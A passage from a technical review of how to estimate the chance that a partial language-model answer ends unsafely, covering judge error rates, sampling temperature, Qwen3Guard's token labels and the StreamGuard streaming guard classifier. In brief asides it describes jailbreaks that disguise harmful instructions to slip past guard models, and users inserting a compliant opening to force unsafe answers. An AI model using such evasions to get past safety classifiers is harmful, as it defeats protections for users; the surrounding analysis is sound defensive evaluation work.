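$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat p) \approx \frac{\dfrac{r(1-r)}{N} + (1-p)^2\,\dfrac{\mathrm{FPR}(1-\mathrm{FPR})}{n_{\text{safe}}} + p^2\,\dfrac{\mathrm{TPR}(1-\mathrm{TPR})}{n_{\text{unsafe}}}}{(\mathrm{TPR}-\mathrm{FPR})^2}$$

where $n_{\text{safe}}$ and $n_{\text{unsafe}}$ are the numbers of human-labelled answers used to measure the error rates. Suppose first that the error rates are known exactly. At a true risk of 0.05, CalibEval needs about 2.5 times as many continuations as a perfect judge for the same standard error, and GPT-5 needs about 15 times as many.

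In practice, the judge's error rates are also estimates. With 500 safe and 500 unsafe human-labelled answers, the uncertainty in them contributes a standard error of 0.011 for CalibEval and 0.036 for GPT-5, regardless of the number of continuations. This hardly matters with 16 continuations, but it makes a risk of 0.001 unmeasurable. Reducing the relative error to 50% at that risk would take about 280,000 human-labelled safe answers for CalibEval. Importance sampling and Weighted Ensemble reduce only the sampling error.

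Most of the human labels should go to whichever kind of answer, safe or unsafe, contributes more uncertainty. For CalibEval at a true risk of 0.05, the rule Lee and colleagues derive assigns labels to roughly nine safe answers for every unsafe one.

If a judge misses most failures, the true risk can be high even when it flags nothing. *Catching One in Five* (2026) studied a judge of customer transaction agents that caught only about a fifth of the failure patterns. If a judge with a TPR of 0.2 flags none of 16 continuations, the 95% upper limit on the flagged share is 0.17, and dividing by the TPR gives an upper limit of 0.85 on the true risk. The paper argues that without independent human labels, a reported rate of 0% sets no limit on the true rate, because the judge's miss rate is unknown.

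### When error rates differ between prefixes

Lee and colleagues show that the correction stays valid when the human-labelled set has a different share of unsafe answers from the set under test. A calibration set in which half the answers are unsafe can therefore be used for prefixes that rarely lead to unsafe answers. But the judge must have the same TPR and FPR on both sets, and there is good reason to doubt that it does when the answers are partial.

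*SARSteer* (2025), a paper on making audio-language models safer, compared a judge's labels with human labels on 500 answers. The judge missed 3 of 186 unsafe answers and flagged 43 of 314 safe ones, a false positive rate of 0.137. All 43 began with a clear refusal and then discussed the topic harmlessly, for example by explaining the danger. A risky opening can naturally continue this way, whereas an opening like "I can't help with that" will often lead to a short refusal that a judge has little reason to flag.

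Suppose two prefixes have no real risk, and a judge with CalibEval's average error rates has an FPR of 0.137 on the continuations of one and 0.01 on those of the other. Correcting both with the average FPR of 0.058 gives estimates of 0.09 and −0.05. The correction removes the average bias but leaves a spurious difference between the two prefixes.

The same problem can reverse a comparison between models. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026), a judge graded two models' answers to biology questions. Gemma 3 was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but the judge's raw labels put it 12.7 points behind. The correction with shared error rates put it 33 points behind, with a 95% interval that excluded zero. The judge's TPR minus FPR was only 0.09 on Gemma's answers, compared with 0.38 on Qwen's.

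A judge's error rate also varies with the style and subject of the answer. Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thy Judge*, found that changing the style of the answers could raise a safety judge's rate of missed harm by up to 0.24. According to *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026), judges are better at spotting explicit violence than bad advice in regulated fields such as finance. They also change their verdicts when someone paraphrases or translates an answer.

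Published accuracy figures for judges vary widely, largely because the test answers differ. In *When Safety Speaks a Language* (2026), the majority vote of three judge models matched human labels about 94% of the time. In *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), four safety judges were right only slightly more than half the time on answers that models gave under attack. But people had labelled only answers that a separate judge had already flagged as harmful, which removed nearly all the easy refusals. The judges should do better on an ordinary batch of continuations, which would contain many such refusals. Low accuracy is still a concern for borderline answers, and for rare-event methods that deliberately collect whatever a judge flags.

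One remedy is to have people label some continuations of the prefix being assessed. PPI++ starts with the share of this subset that people labelled unsafe. It then adds $\lambda$ times the difference between the share the judge marks unsafe among all continuations and the share it marks unsafe in the subset. Fiedler found PPI++ the most reliable of the methods tested, though it still overstated Gemma's lead in biology. At a true risk of 0.06, the best $\lambda$ is about 0.5 for a judge with CalibEval's error rates and 0.13 for one with GPT-5's, so the estimate in the second case depends almost entirely on the human labels.

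### Counting harm or grading it

A binary judge gives a mild insult and a working bomb recipe the same label. Ji and colleagues divide unsafe answers into minor, moderate and severe. Suppose a provider scores minor harm as 0.2 and severe harm as 1. A prefix with a 50% chance of minor harm then has the same average score, 0.1, as one with a 10% chance of severe harm, although the first is five times as risky by the binary measure.

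Severity grades are harder to get right than yes-or-no labels. The classifier from Ji and colleagues found 94% of unsafe answers, but it assigned the correct severity to only 47% of minor cases, 85% of moderate cases and 64% of severe cases. A provider that cares mostly about severe harm could estimate its probability separately instead of averaging it with lesser harms, but would need a judge that reliably identifies severe cases.

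### Temperature and truncated sampling

The estimated risk would vary with the sampling temperature even if the judge made no errors. Changing the temperature from 1 to $\tau$ raises each token's probability to the power $1/\tau$ and rescales the results to sum to 1.

The table applies this to the single choice between "understand" and "gather" after the bomb prefix. As before, the original model picks "gather" with probability 0.4 at temperature 1, and its risk is 5% after "understand" and 70% after "gather". A hypothetical safer model picks "gather" with probability 0.05, and its corresponding risks are 1% and 35%. A hypothetical less safe model has the same risks after each word as the original but picks "gather" with probability 0.6. For simplicity, the table keeps each model's risks after the two words fixed across temperatures, although in reality they would change too.

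| Temperature for this word | Original model | Safer model | Less safe model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (greedy) | 0.05 | 0.010 | 0.70 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.011 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 | 0.28 | 0.015 | 0.47 |
| 1 | 0.31 | 0.027 | 0.44 |

Lowering the temperature makes the first two models safer and the third more dangerous, because it makes each model's most likely next word even more likely. No general factor converts a risk measured at one temperature into the risk at another. Huang and colleagues sampled at temperature 1 and Kavumba and colleagues at 0.7, so their estimates would differ even for the same model, prefix and judge.

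The estimate is especially sensitive to temperature when unsafe continuations depend on unlikely tokens. If two tokens have probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 at temperature 1, the probability of the less likely one falls to 0.0014 at temperature 0.7 and to 0.0001 at 0.5.

Many systems also truncate the distribution. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most probable tokens. Top-p sampling adds tokens in order of probability until their total reaches a set level, such as 0.95, and discards the rest. In the example with 0.99 and 0.01, top-p sampling at 0.95 discards the second token, so the estimate excludes any harm that follows only from that token. If the discarded token would have started a refusal, truncation raises the estimated risk instead.

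Ji and colleagues observed that raising the temperature could produce garbled text. *When Safety Speaks a Language* instructed its judges to count incoherent or repetitive answers as safe. With such a judge, the measured risk could fall at very high temperatures simply because the answers stop making sense.

### Harm after the length limit

Huang and colleagues limited answers to 512 tokens, or nearly 400 English words. If a long introduction delays an answer's first dangerous instruction until token 600, the text given to the judge won't include it. Suppose 30% of full answers are unsafe, but a third of those become unsafe only after the limit. The measured share will then converge to 20%, even with a perfect judge.

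A length limit can also make an answer look worse than it is. An essay that quotes a hateful claim and then refutes it may seem hateful if the limit cuts it off right after the quotation.

Researchers can show how much the length limit matters by counting the continuations that reach it. If 5 of 16 continuations are unsafe and 4 of the safe ones were cut off, the unsafe share without a limit could be from 5/16 (0.31) to 9/16 (0.56), before sampling error. This range assumes that the 5 unsafe continuations would stay unsafe if they ran longer.

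A fixed limit on continuation length also distorts comparisons within one answer. A 512-token continuation reaches token 522 if it starts from token 10, but token 812 if it starts from token 300. The later estimate covers more of the answer, so the measured risk can rise between the two points even if the true risk does not. Limiting the answer's total length instead avoids this.

### Whose continuations?

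The safer model in the table has a risk of 0.027 at temperature 1, less than a tenth of the original model's, so an estimate from either model would be wrong for a service that runs the other. Continuations from a base model could likewise greatly overstate the risk of its chat version. The Qwen team found that its safety-trained models rarely produced unsafe text, so it used base models, which lacked that training, to write unsafe examples for Qwen3Guard.

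Kavumba and colleagues wanted a classifier that works with many chatbots, so they sampled four continuations from each of four models: Llama 3 8B and 70B, and Qwen2.5 7B and 72B. Averaging across models makes the estimate depend less on any one of them, and in their tests the choice of models affected how often the classifier intervened in time. But if a prefix's risks under the four models were 0.02, 0.05, 0.10 and 0.75, the classifier's training target would be 0.23, which is wrong for all four. A service that runs only one of these models should sample from that model, with the same system prompt and settings its users get.

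### Prefixes the model did not write

The risk from an unsafe prefix depends on whether the model or someone else wrote it. In the earlier example, the model opens with "Sure, here are the steps" in only 1 of 1,000 answers. If 90% of the continuations from there are unsafe, this opening adds 0.0009 to the risk when users can only send the request, but the risk is 0.9 when a user inserts the opening.

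For ProbGuard, the models under study wrote their own prefixes. For StreamGuard, Kavumba and colleagues took prefixes from answers in existing safety datasets and had their four models continue them. Some of these prefixes may be text that a well-trained chatbot would almost never write. Given such a prefix, the chatbot might stop and refuse or continue in the same style, but neither outcome shows how often it would write that prefix on its own.

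The model's own token probabilities can be used to measure how unusual a supplied prefix is. Ten tokens with a typical probability of 0.5 each have a joint probability of about 0.001, and ten with a typical probability of 0.1 have a joint probability of about one in ten billion. Long texts always have low probabilities, so the fair comparison is with prefixes of the same length that the model wrote for the same prompt. If most supplied prefixes are far less probable than the model's own, their average risk applies to the dataset they came from and may be far from the average risk of the model's own answers.

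## Sampled continuations compared with a judge that reads only the prefix

Sampled continuations show how an answer is likely to end. A judge that reads only the prefix can assess whether the text is already unsafe. Qwen3Guard's developers used both methods on the same prefixes and counted a token as unsafe only when both found it unsafe.

### How Qwen3Guard labels tokens

The streaming version of Qwen3Guard labels each token of an answer as it appears. To train it, the team needed to know where the harm begins in each unsafe answer, but their data had labels only for whole answers. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* describes how they derived token labels for answers already labelled unsafe or controversial.

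1. Cut the answer after each token, which gives one prefix per token.
2. Have several language models continue each prefix, and have Qwen3Guard-Gen, the version that reads complete text, judge each full answer.
3. Flag the prefix if at least 85% of the full answers are unsafe or controversial.
4. Give each flagged prefix to a larger model, Qwen3-235B-A22B, with instructions to judge only the words present and not to predict what follows.
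5. Find the first token at which both tests call the text unsafe. That token and all later ones get the answer's original label, and all earlier ones count as safe.

The team added the larger model because they thought sampling could overestimate a token's risk. They explain that a harmless prefix can have mostly unsafe continuations, because language models can be prone to harmful output whatever the latest token is. Suppose 15 of 16 continuations of "To build a bomb, first you must" gave instructions. The sampling test would flag "must", but the larger model should judge the seven words harmless, so the token would keep the label "safe".

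### Sampling error or a different question?

If 94% of continuations really end unsafe, then 0.94 is the correct future risk, however harmless the seven words are, so "overestimate" is the wrong word for this case.

Sampling more continuations reduces sampling error but not this disagreement. If a model nearly always fulfils a particular harmful request, the risk may already be 0.9 when the answer consists only of the word "The". The 85% test then flags that word 79% of the time with 16 continuations and 90% of the time with 64. The two methods disagree because sampling predicts whether the response will become harmful, while the training label is supposed to record whether it already is. The team were right to let the larger model overrule the samples for a boundary detector, but the same rule would suppress the warnings that an early-warning system is meant to give.

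The team's complaint makes more sense if it is about blaming the word "The" for the risk. In the example, the risk was already about 0.9 before the answer began, so "The" did not raise it. Comparing the risk before and after each token would show this, but a fixed cut-off of 85% cannot. The estimate may also be too high if the models writing the continuations comply more readily than the model that wrote the answer.

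If both judges were faultless, the combined rule would put the boundary exactly where the larger model alone would, because a prefix that already contains working instructions has a future risk close to 1 and so passes the 85% test. In practice, sampling can rule out some of the larger model's false alarms, and it reduces the number of prefixes that model has to evaluate.

### The 85% rule with few continuations

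The report's description gives no number of continuations per prefix. It says that 85% matched human annotations well in pilot experiments, but gives no figure for the match. The number matters because the share can only move in steps. With 4 continuations, all of them must be unsafe to reach 85%. With 8, seven must be, and with 16, fourteen. The binomial distribution gives the chance that a single prefix is flagged:

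| True risk | 8 continuations | 16 continuations | 64 continuations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 11% | 2% | under 0.1% |
| 0.7 | 26% | 10% | 0.3% |
| 0.8 | 50% | 35% | 15% |
| 0.9 | 81% | 79% | 90% |

A stricter cut-off that required all 16 continuations to be flagged would miss many prefixes that already contain unsafe instructions. If the judge catches 95% of unsafe answers, all 16 continuations of such a prefix will be flagged only 44% of the time, while at least 14 will be flagged 96% of the time.

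Testing every token and keeping the first one that passes tends to place the flag too early. Suppose an answer has a risk of 0.7 for its first 20 tokens, and the first real instruction appears at token 21. With 16 fresh continuations per token, the sampling test has an 88% chance of flagging at least one of the first 20 tokens, and half the time it flags one of the first seven. When the flag comes late, the delay is small, because once the risk is close to 1 the test rarely fails for more than a token or two. With 64 continuations, the chance of an early flag falls to 5%, so this bias is sampling error, unlike the disagreement over "The".

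Requiring two flagged tokens in a row would cut the 88% to about 16%. The finished Qwen3Guard classifier uses such a rule when it checks live answers, but the labelling procedure puts the boundary at the first token that passes both tests. The larger model should reject most of the early flags, but it can make a mistake at each one, and a single prefix where both tests are wrong puts the boundary too early.

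Counting from the first threshold crossing can also make a finished classifier seem to detect unsafe answers earlier than it does. *PGuard* (2026), which describes a guard model for systems that handle images and text, reports that of the unsafe answers the model detected, 86.3% were flagged within the first 10% of their length. This measure uses the first token whose score crosses the threshold, so a noisy score that crosses it by chance could count as early detection. The paper separately measures how many flagged answers contain a run of consecutive high scores, which is better evidence that the classifier has recognised unsafe content.

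It is hard to check how well Qwen3Guard's labels place the boundary. Human annotators often disagreed about the exact token, so the team had them mark the first unsafe sentence instead, and kept 813 answers on which they agreed. The classifier's first flag fell in the marked sentence about 86% of the time. But Kavumba and colleagues found that the marked sentence is the first sentence in 91% of these answers, so a detector that always flagged the first token would have scored higher.

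### Step labels in mathematics

The Qwen3Guard team took their idea from research on mathematical reasoning, where researchers had already made measurements relevant to the same dispute. A process reward model scores each step of a solution, so it can detect a wrong step even when the final answer is right. Training one requires a label for each step, and paying people to write these labels is expensive.

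*Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) used sampling instead. A language model completed each partial solution eight times, and a program compared the final answers with the known correct one. Each step's soft label was the share of completions that reached the correct answer, and its hard label was 1 if any did and 0 otherwise.

To test the labels, the researchers annotated 160 steps by hand. The hard labels were 86% accurate with four completions per step, but accuracy declined with more completions because a wrong step had more chances to pass as correct. If a model recovers from a wrong step 10% of the time, that step passes 34% of the time with four completions and 81% of the time with 16. Soft labels moved closer to the human labels as the number of completions grew. Reward models trained on either kind of label performed about equally well.

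Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, compared step labels produced by sampling, by a model judge and by humans. They labelled the steps of 860,000 solutions twice, once by sampling eight completions per step and once by having a 72-billion-parameter model judge each step. The human labels came from 264,000 samples in a separate dataset, PRM800K. They trained a 7-billion-parameter reward model on each set of labels and tested all three on ProcessBench, where a model must find the first wrong step in a solution or recognise that there is none. The score, F1, is the harmonic mean of the accuracy on flawed solutions and the accuracy on correct ones.

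| Source of labels | GSM8K (school level) | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | 74.0 | 47.3 | 19.4 | 19.8 | 40.1 |
| Model as judge | 60.9 | 49.5 | 39.4 | 36.1 | 46.5 |
| People | 68.2 | 62.6 | 50.7 | 44.3 | 56.5 |

Sampling gave the best labels for the easiest problems and the worst for the hardest. On OlympiadBench, the model trained on sampled labels recognised only 41.3% of the fully correct solutions as correct, compared with 97.1% for the model trained on the judge's labels. This is probably because the completing model often fails on hard problems even when every step so far is right, which causes sampling to mark correct steps as wrong. Similarly, a harmless prefix can have harmful continuations. Sampling and the judge labelled the same solutions, so comparing them is cleaner than comparing either with PRM800K. PRM800K contains different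 solutions, so some of its advantage may be unrelated to who wrote the labels.

When the task was to pick the best of eight finished solutions, the order reversed. The reward model trained on sampled labels averaged 65.9% accuracy, against 65.3% for the one trained on the judge's labels and 64.9% for the one trained on human labels. The gaps are tiny, and a simple majority vote among the eight solutions beat all three models with 66.2%. Still, the direction is what one would expect, because picking the best solution requires a forecast of the final answer, and sampled labels train a model to forecast. Zhang and colleagues similarly distinguish a reward model, which evaluates the current step, from a value model, which estimates the chance of eventual success.

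They then kept only the solutions in which sampling and the judge placed the first error at the same step, which was about 40% of them. A reward model trained on these found errors far better than one trained on all the sampled labels, and about as well as one trained on all the judge's labels. They applied the same filter to a larger dataset to train their final 7-billion-parameter model, which scored 73.5 on average. The judge that had helped to filter its data scored 61.2 on the same test. The larger dataset may account for part of the improvement, but requiring agreement between the methods seems to remove errors that either would make alone.

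When the methods disagree, Zhang and colleagues discard the solution, whereas Qwen3Guard keeps the answer and treats the disputed tokens as safe. This tends to move the boundary between safe and unsafe tokens later in the answer.

The two projects did arrive at similar cut-offs. Zhang and colleagues varied the share of successful completions needed to call a step correct, and got the best results when one success in eight was enough. A step then counts as wrong only if every completion fails, much as Qwen3Guard flags a token only if almost every continuation is unsafe. A forecast is closest to a judgment of the text already written when nearly all the sampled continuations agree.

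### Can sampling do without the judge?

In *SCAN*, Ding, Shi and colleagues (2025) confirmed that sampled step labels are noisy but argued that much of the noise can be removed without a stronger judge. They had four models sample eight completions from each step of solutions in ProcessBench, which has human labels for 3,400 solutions. The sampled labels placed the first error too early mostly on questions that the model could rarely answer. They placed it too late when the model repaired a wrong step in some completions and failed only after further mistakes had accumulated.

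To correct for this, they use the model's success rate on the whole question. They drop questions the model seldom gets right, and near the suspected error they divide the share of successful completions by that overall rate, capping the result at 1. A reward model trained this way on 197,000 solutions scored 59.1 on ProcessBench, slightly above the 56.5 for human labels but well below the 73.5 for Zhang and colleagues' filter. Plain sampling therefore did poorly partly because of how researchers used the samples, although the best of the three results still relied on a judge.

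The same correction could work for safety. If only 10% of a model's answers to a request end safely, and the share is still 10% after the word "The", the ratio is 1, so the word has not made an unsafe ending more likely. Once the answer has given working instructions, the safe share and the ratio are both 0. This would address the Qwen3Guard team's objection without a second judge, but it needs large samples, because 16 continuations of a prefix with a 10% safe share will include no safe ending 19% of the time.

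Other work has found similar weaknesses. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) reports that sampled labels depend heavily on which model writes the completions, and that models that correct themselves make wrong steps look right. *Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models* (2026) models the number of successes with a binomial distribution and concludes that a "correct" label is least reliable when few completions succeeded. This seems to conflict with the finding that one success in eight should be enough to label a step correct. A plausible explanation is that raising the cut-off relabels these doubtful steps as wrong, even though many are correct and just hard to complete. Leaving them out of the training data would avoid mislabelling them either way.

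Mathematics is an imperfect guide to safety because a model can correct a faulty calculation and still reach the right answer, but it cannot take back instructions that the user has already read. Sampling should therefore place the boundary too late less often for unsafe responses than for mathematical errors.

### Which prefixes each method gets wrong

A judge that reads only the prefix can block safe responses and miss harmful ones. *FreoStream* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a streaming guard model that blocks an answer at the word "overdose" in "how to overdose", although the text is about preventing overdoses. The paper also points out that jailbreaks can hide harmful intent in words that look harmless individually.

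When the streaming classifier in their system flags a token, a second version of the same small model predicts a summary of the rest of the answer, reasons about the whole answer and gives its own verdict. The system blocks the answer only if both verdicts are "unsafe". On four sets of sensitive but harmless requests, this reduced the average rate of wrongly blocked answers from 28.7% to 7.2%. The average success rate of jailbreak attacks rose only from 12.0% to 12.5%. The result shows that many false alarms come from not knowing what follows, but it doesn't measure how well sampled continuations would do, because the second model predicts one future instead of sampling many.

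The table lists the typical mistakes when the question is whether the text so far is unsafe.

| Prefix | Sampled continuations | Judge of the prefix alone |
|---|---|---|
| "The", in reply to a harmful request the model nearly always fulfils | Flagged too early | Correctly passed |
| "How to overdose", in a text on prevention | Passed if most continuations stay on prevention | May be flagged |
| Harmful instructions disguised as a coding exercise | Flagged if the full answers make the harm plain | May be missed |
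| Working instructions followed by the start of an apology | May be missed if the judge excuses answers that end with a retraction | Usually flagged |

Requiring both methods to agree corrects the false alarms in the first two rows but not the misses in the last two, because a token is still labelled safe if either method misses the harm. A classifier trained on these labels may learn to overlook the disguised harm that jailbreaks rely on.

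Another option is to keep both results. *Better Process Supervision with Bi-directional Rewarding Signals* (2025) trains a mathematical reward model with one label for whether the current step is correct and another for the chance of eventual success. A guard model built this way could classify the bomb prefix as safe so far but estimate a 94% risk of the response becoming unsafe, as in the example where 15 of 16 continuations gave instructions. The service could then hold the next sentence for a closer check without treating the seven words as a violation.

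## StreamGuard: a classifier trained on sampled future risk

StreamGuard learns to predict the result of sampling, so the live system doesn't need to generate any continuations. Kavumba and colleagues sampled continuations in advance, using answers from publicly available safety datasets.

### From sampled endings to training labels

The answers came from four datasets: WildGuardTrain, Aegis 2.0, ToxicChat and BeaverTails. To label a token, the researchers proceeded as follows.

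1. Cut the answer after that token.
2. Have four models (Llama 3 8B and 70B, Qwen2.5 7B and 72B) write four continuations each, at a temperature of 0.7.
3. Judge the 16 full answers with Qwen3Guard-8B in strict mode.
4. Average the 16 verdicts. The average is the token's soft target, a training label between 0 and 1.

The last token of each answer instead gets the dataset's label for the whole answer, 0 or 1. The researchers sampled continuations only for harmful prompts, because harmless prompts in these datasets never led to unsafe answers. Answers to harmless prompts presumably have a target of 0 throughout.

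StreamGuard is a language model with an extra linear layer that turns the model's internal state after each token into a score between 0 and 1. Kavumba and colleagues trained the whole model with binary cross-entropy loss. In their tests, an answer counts as unsafe once the score exceeds 0.5 for two tokens in a row, the same rule Qwen3Guard-Stream uses.

### Why noisy targets still teach the true risk

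A target from 16 continuations is often wrong by 0.1 or more, but the loss function makes this less of a problem than it seems. For a target $v$ and a score $f$, the cross-entropy loss is

$$\ell(f, v) = -v \ln f - (1-v)\ln(1-f)$$

The target only multiplies the logarithms and never appears inside them. Averaging the loss over all the targets that sampling could produce therefore gives the same formula, with $v$ replaced by its average, the risk $r$:

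$$\mathbb{E}[\ell] = -r \ln f - (1-r)\ln(1-f)$$

The slope of this curve is $(f-r)/\big(f(1-f)\big)$, which is zero only at $f = r$. The score with the lowest expected loss is therefore the true risk, however few continuations go into each target. Absolute error does not have this property. With one continuation per prefix, the best score under absolute error for a prefix with a risk of 0.31 would be 0, because 0 is the more common label.

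The noise does make the risk harder to learn, because a classifier rarely sees the same prefix in more than one answer and has to average over similar ones. For 100 similar prefixes with a risk of 0.31, the average target has a standard error of 0.012 with 16 continuations per prefix and 0.046 with one.

Errors that all the targets share, such as the judge's mistakes and the habits of the four models, do not cancel.

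### Results against Qwen3Guard-Stream

Kavumba and colleagues compared StreamGuard with Qwen3Guard-Stream, which was trained on labels marking where an answer becomes unsafe. The table shows both systems at three sizes, with Qwen3Guard-Stream in strict mode.

| Classifier | Output F1 | Stopped in time | Stopped late | Missed | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StreamGuard, Llama 3 8B | 81.9 | 92.6% | 2.5% | 4.9% | 4.5% |
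| Qwen3Guard-Stream 8B | 80.4 | 89.9% | 2.2% | 7.9% | 4.6% |
| StreamGuard, Llama 3 3B | 81.0 | 92.4% | 2.8% | 4.8% | 6.0% |
| Qwen3Guard-Stream 4B | 81.0 | 91.0% | 2.7% | 6.3% | 4.9% |
| StreamGuard, Qwen3 0.6B | 79.4 | 92.3% | 3.0% | 4.7% | 7.2% |
| Qwen3Guard-Stream 0.6B | 78.8 | 88.3% | 2.1% | 9.6% | 7.1% |

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged answers that are unsafe) and recall (the share of unsafe answers that the classifier flags), averaged over six benchmarks. The next three columns use the 813 unsafe answers in which people marked the first unsafe sentence. A stop is in time if it comes by the end of that sentence. The false positives are flagged safe answers from XSTest-Resp, a benchmark whose safe answers share much of their wording with unsafe requests.

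At 8 billion parameters, StreamGuard missed about 40 of the 813 answers and Qwen3Guard-Stream missed about 64. StreamGuard also stopped 22 more in time. The difference in misses is unlikely to be due to chance alone, since it is about 2.5 standard errors even if the two sets of results are treated as independent. The false positive rates are practically the same, at 4.6% for Qwen3Guard-Stream and 4.5% for StreamGuard, whose rate is an average over three training runs. Qwen3Guard-Stream's rates are consistent with a set of 368 safe answers, which would mean 17 false alarms for Qwen3Guard-Stream and an average of between 16 and 17 for StreamGuard.

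The comparison at 8 billion parameters is also the one that favours StreamGuard most clearly. Qwen3Guard-Stream's 4B version has a higher output F1 than its 8B version and misses fewer unsafe answers. StreamGuard's 3B version has the same output F1 as that 4B version and misses about 12 fewer unsafe answers, but it flags more safe ones. Lowering a classifier's threshold would have much the same effect, so this result doesn't show that StreamGuard is better at telling safe answers from unsafe ones.

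More than half of StreamGuard's net gain in output F1 over Qwen3Guard-Stream at 8B comes from one benchmark, SafeRLHF, where StreamGuard scores 69.2 and Qwen3Guard-Stream 64.6. The average gain on the other five is 0.8 points. Some of that may come from using published scores for Qwen3Guard-Stream. When Kavumba and colleagues ran the 8B Qwen3Guard-Stream model on XSTest-Resp themselves, it scored 88.9, compared with 87.5 in the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*.

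Classifiers are still less accurate when they read only part of an answer. The 8B version of Qwen3Guard that reads complete answers averages 83.6 on the same six benchmarks. Its streaming counterpart averages 3.2 points lower, and StreamGuard closes about half of that gap.

### What the tests leave out

*HaloGuard 2.0* (2026), which describes a more recent streaming classifier, names two errors that only streaming guard models can make: stopping an answer that would have stayed safe, and stopping one after the user has already seen unsafe text. The 813 answers are all unsafe, so they measure only the second error. The test also scores a stop at the first word of the marked sentence the same as a stop at the last, so the table doesn't show how much earlier a forecast can warn.

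In principle, XSTest-Resp and the other output benchmarks favour boundary detection because they label each answer by its complete text. A perfect boundary detector would make no mistakes on them, but a perfect forecaster would flag some of their safe answers. If an answer reaches a risk of 0.6 and then turns into a refusal, the benchmark counts a false positive even though the forecast was correct. StreamGuard still has a slightly higher F1 than Qwen3Guard, which suggests that such answers are rare in the benchmarks or that errors in Qwen3Guard's boundary labels cancel its advantage.

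### Is it the sampled labels?

The two 8B systems differ in their base models and training answers as well as their labels. StreamGuard started from Llama 3 and Qwen3Guard-Stream from Qwen3. The base model alone can affect the results considerably. When Kavumba and colleagues trained Gemma 3 1B instead of Llama 3 1B on StreamGuard's labels, output F1 rose from 80.2 to 81.3 and the share of missed answers fell from 5.5% to 3.5%. These changes are about two thirds as large as the differences between the two 8B systems.

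The models in the last two rows of the table are from the same family and are the same size, which removes most of this problem. StreamGuard missed about 38 unsafe answers and Qwen3Guard-Stream missed 78, with nearly equal false positive rates on XSTest-Resp. This is the best evidence in the paper that training on sampled risk reduces misses. Better training data seems an unlikely explanation, since StreamGuard was worse at screening users' prompts (F1 of 82.3 against 84.7), a task that doesn't use sampled continuations.

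The gain in output F1 is less convincing. StreamGuard is 6.0 points ahead on SafeRLHF but an average of 0.5 points behind on the other five benchmarks. Classifiers that flag answers more readily seem to do better on SafeRLHF and worse on WildGuardTest. In a separate experiment, making the 8B StreamGuard much more likely to flag answers kept its SafeRLHF score high, at 69.8, but lowered its WildGuardTest score from 77.8 to 71.2. Making it much less likely to flag them produced scores of 63.3 on SafeRLHF and 78.6 on WildGuardTest. The 0.6B StreamGuard is ahead on SafeRLHF and behind on WildGuardTest, as one would expect if it simply flags answers more readily.

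A cleaner experiment would train the same base model on the same answers, once with each set of labels, and set each classifier's threshold to give the same false positive rate. One version could use sampled shares, another boundary labels, and a third each answer's final label copied to all its tokens. The third would need no sampling because the datasets already include the final labels. None of the published ablations (experiments that change one part of the method at a time) makes this comparison.

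### Average, maximum or minimum

The ablations show how different ways of constructing the sampled labels affect the classifier. They all use Llama 3 8B as the base model.

| How the target was made | Output F1 | Stopped in time | Missed | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average, four models (standard) | 81.9 | 92.6% | 4.9% | 4.5% |
| Maximum, four models | 79.0 | 95.1% | 3.8% | 6.8% |
| Minimum, four models | 80.9 | 82.5% | 8.6% | 4.1% |
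| Median, four models | 81.2 | 90.1% | 6.3% | 4.8% |
| Average, Llama 3 8B only | 80.9 | 93.8% | 4.6% | 5.2% |
| Average, Qwen2.5 7B only | 80.4 | 85.9% | 7.8% | 4.4% |

With 0/1 verdicts, the maximum over $N$ continuations is a worst-case measure like those used in toxicity research. For a prefix with risk $p$, it is 1 with probability $1-(1-p)^N$. With 16 continuations, the average target is 0.28 for a risk of 0.02 and 0.56 for a risk of 0.05. It reaches 0.5 at a risk of 0.042, so a classifier that learned these targets perfectly and used a threshold of 0.5 would stop an answer that had a 96% chance of ending safely.

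The minimum is 1 only if all 16 continuations are unsafe, which happens with probability $p^{16}$. The average target therefore reaches 0.5 only when the risk $p$ is 0.96. As a result, the classifier trained on minimums stops an answer only when an unsafe ending is almost certain, and by then the user has often read the unsafe sentence. This explains why it stopped 9.0% of the unsafe answers late, compared with 2.5% for the standard version.

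The maximum also gives too much influence to a single model that often produces unsafe continuations. In the earlier example, one of the four models had a risk of 0.75 and the average target was 0.23. At least one of the 16 continuations would be unsafe 99.8% of the time, so the maximum would nearly always be 1.

False positives rise only from 4.5% to 6.8%, which is surprisingly little given that the effective cut-off drops from 0.5 to about 0.04. This is probably because most prefixes in the tests have a risk near 0 or 1, as in the Qwen3-8B experiment from Huang and colleagues. Another reason may be that only answers to harmful prompts had sampled targets, while the targets for harmless prompts would be 0 under any rule.

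Kavumba and colleagues also tried a "Beta mean", presumably the share calculated after adding one imaginary safe and one imaginary unsafe continuation. It lowered output F1 to 81.4 and raised the share of missed answers to 6.4%. The differences are small, but they fit the earlier argument that raw shares make better training targets than tempered ones.

### Which models write the continuations

The continuation model affected timing more than the choice between StreamGuard and Qwen3Guard-Stream did. A classifier trained only on labels from Llama 3 8B continuations stopped 93.8% of unsafe answers in time, compared with 85.9% for one trained only on labels from Qwen2.5 7B continuations. The difference is 64 of 813 answers, about three times the gap between the 8B versions of StreamGuard and Qwen3Guard-Stream. A likely reason is that Llama continued more of the risky prefixes unsafely, which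 raised the training targets and made the classifier intervene sooner.

Sampling continuations from four models gave the best output F1. With a single model, StreamGuard scored 80.4 or 80.9, about the same as Qwen3Guard-Stream's 80.4. A mixture of two models scored 81.1, below the four-model mixture, even though it apparently used 32 continuations per prefix instead of 16. This makes sense if sampling errors mostly cancel during training but a particular model's biases do not, because more continuations from the same models reduce only the sampling errors.

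### How many tokens need labels

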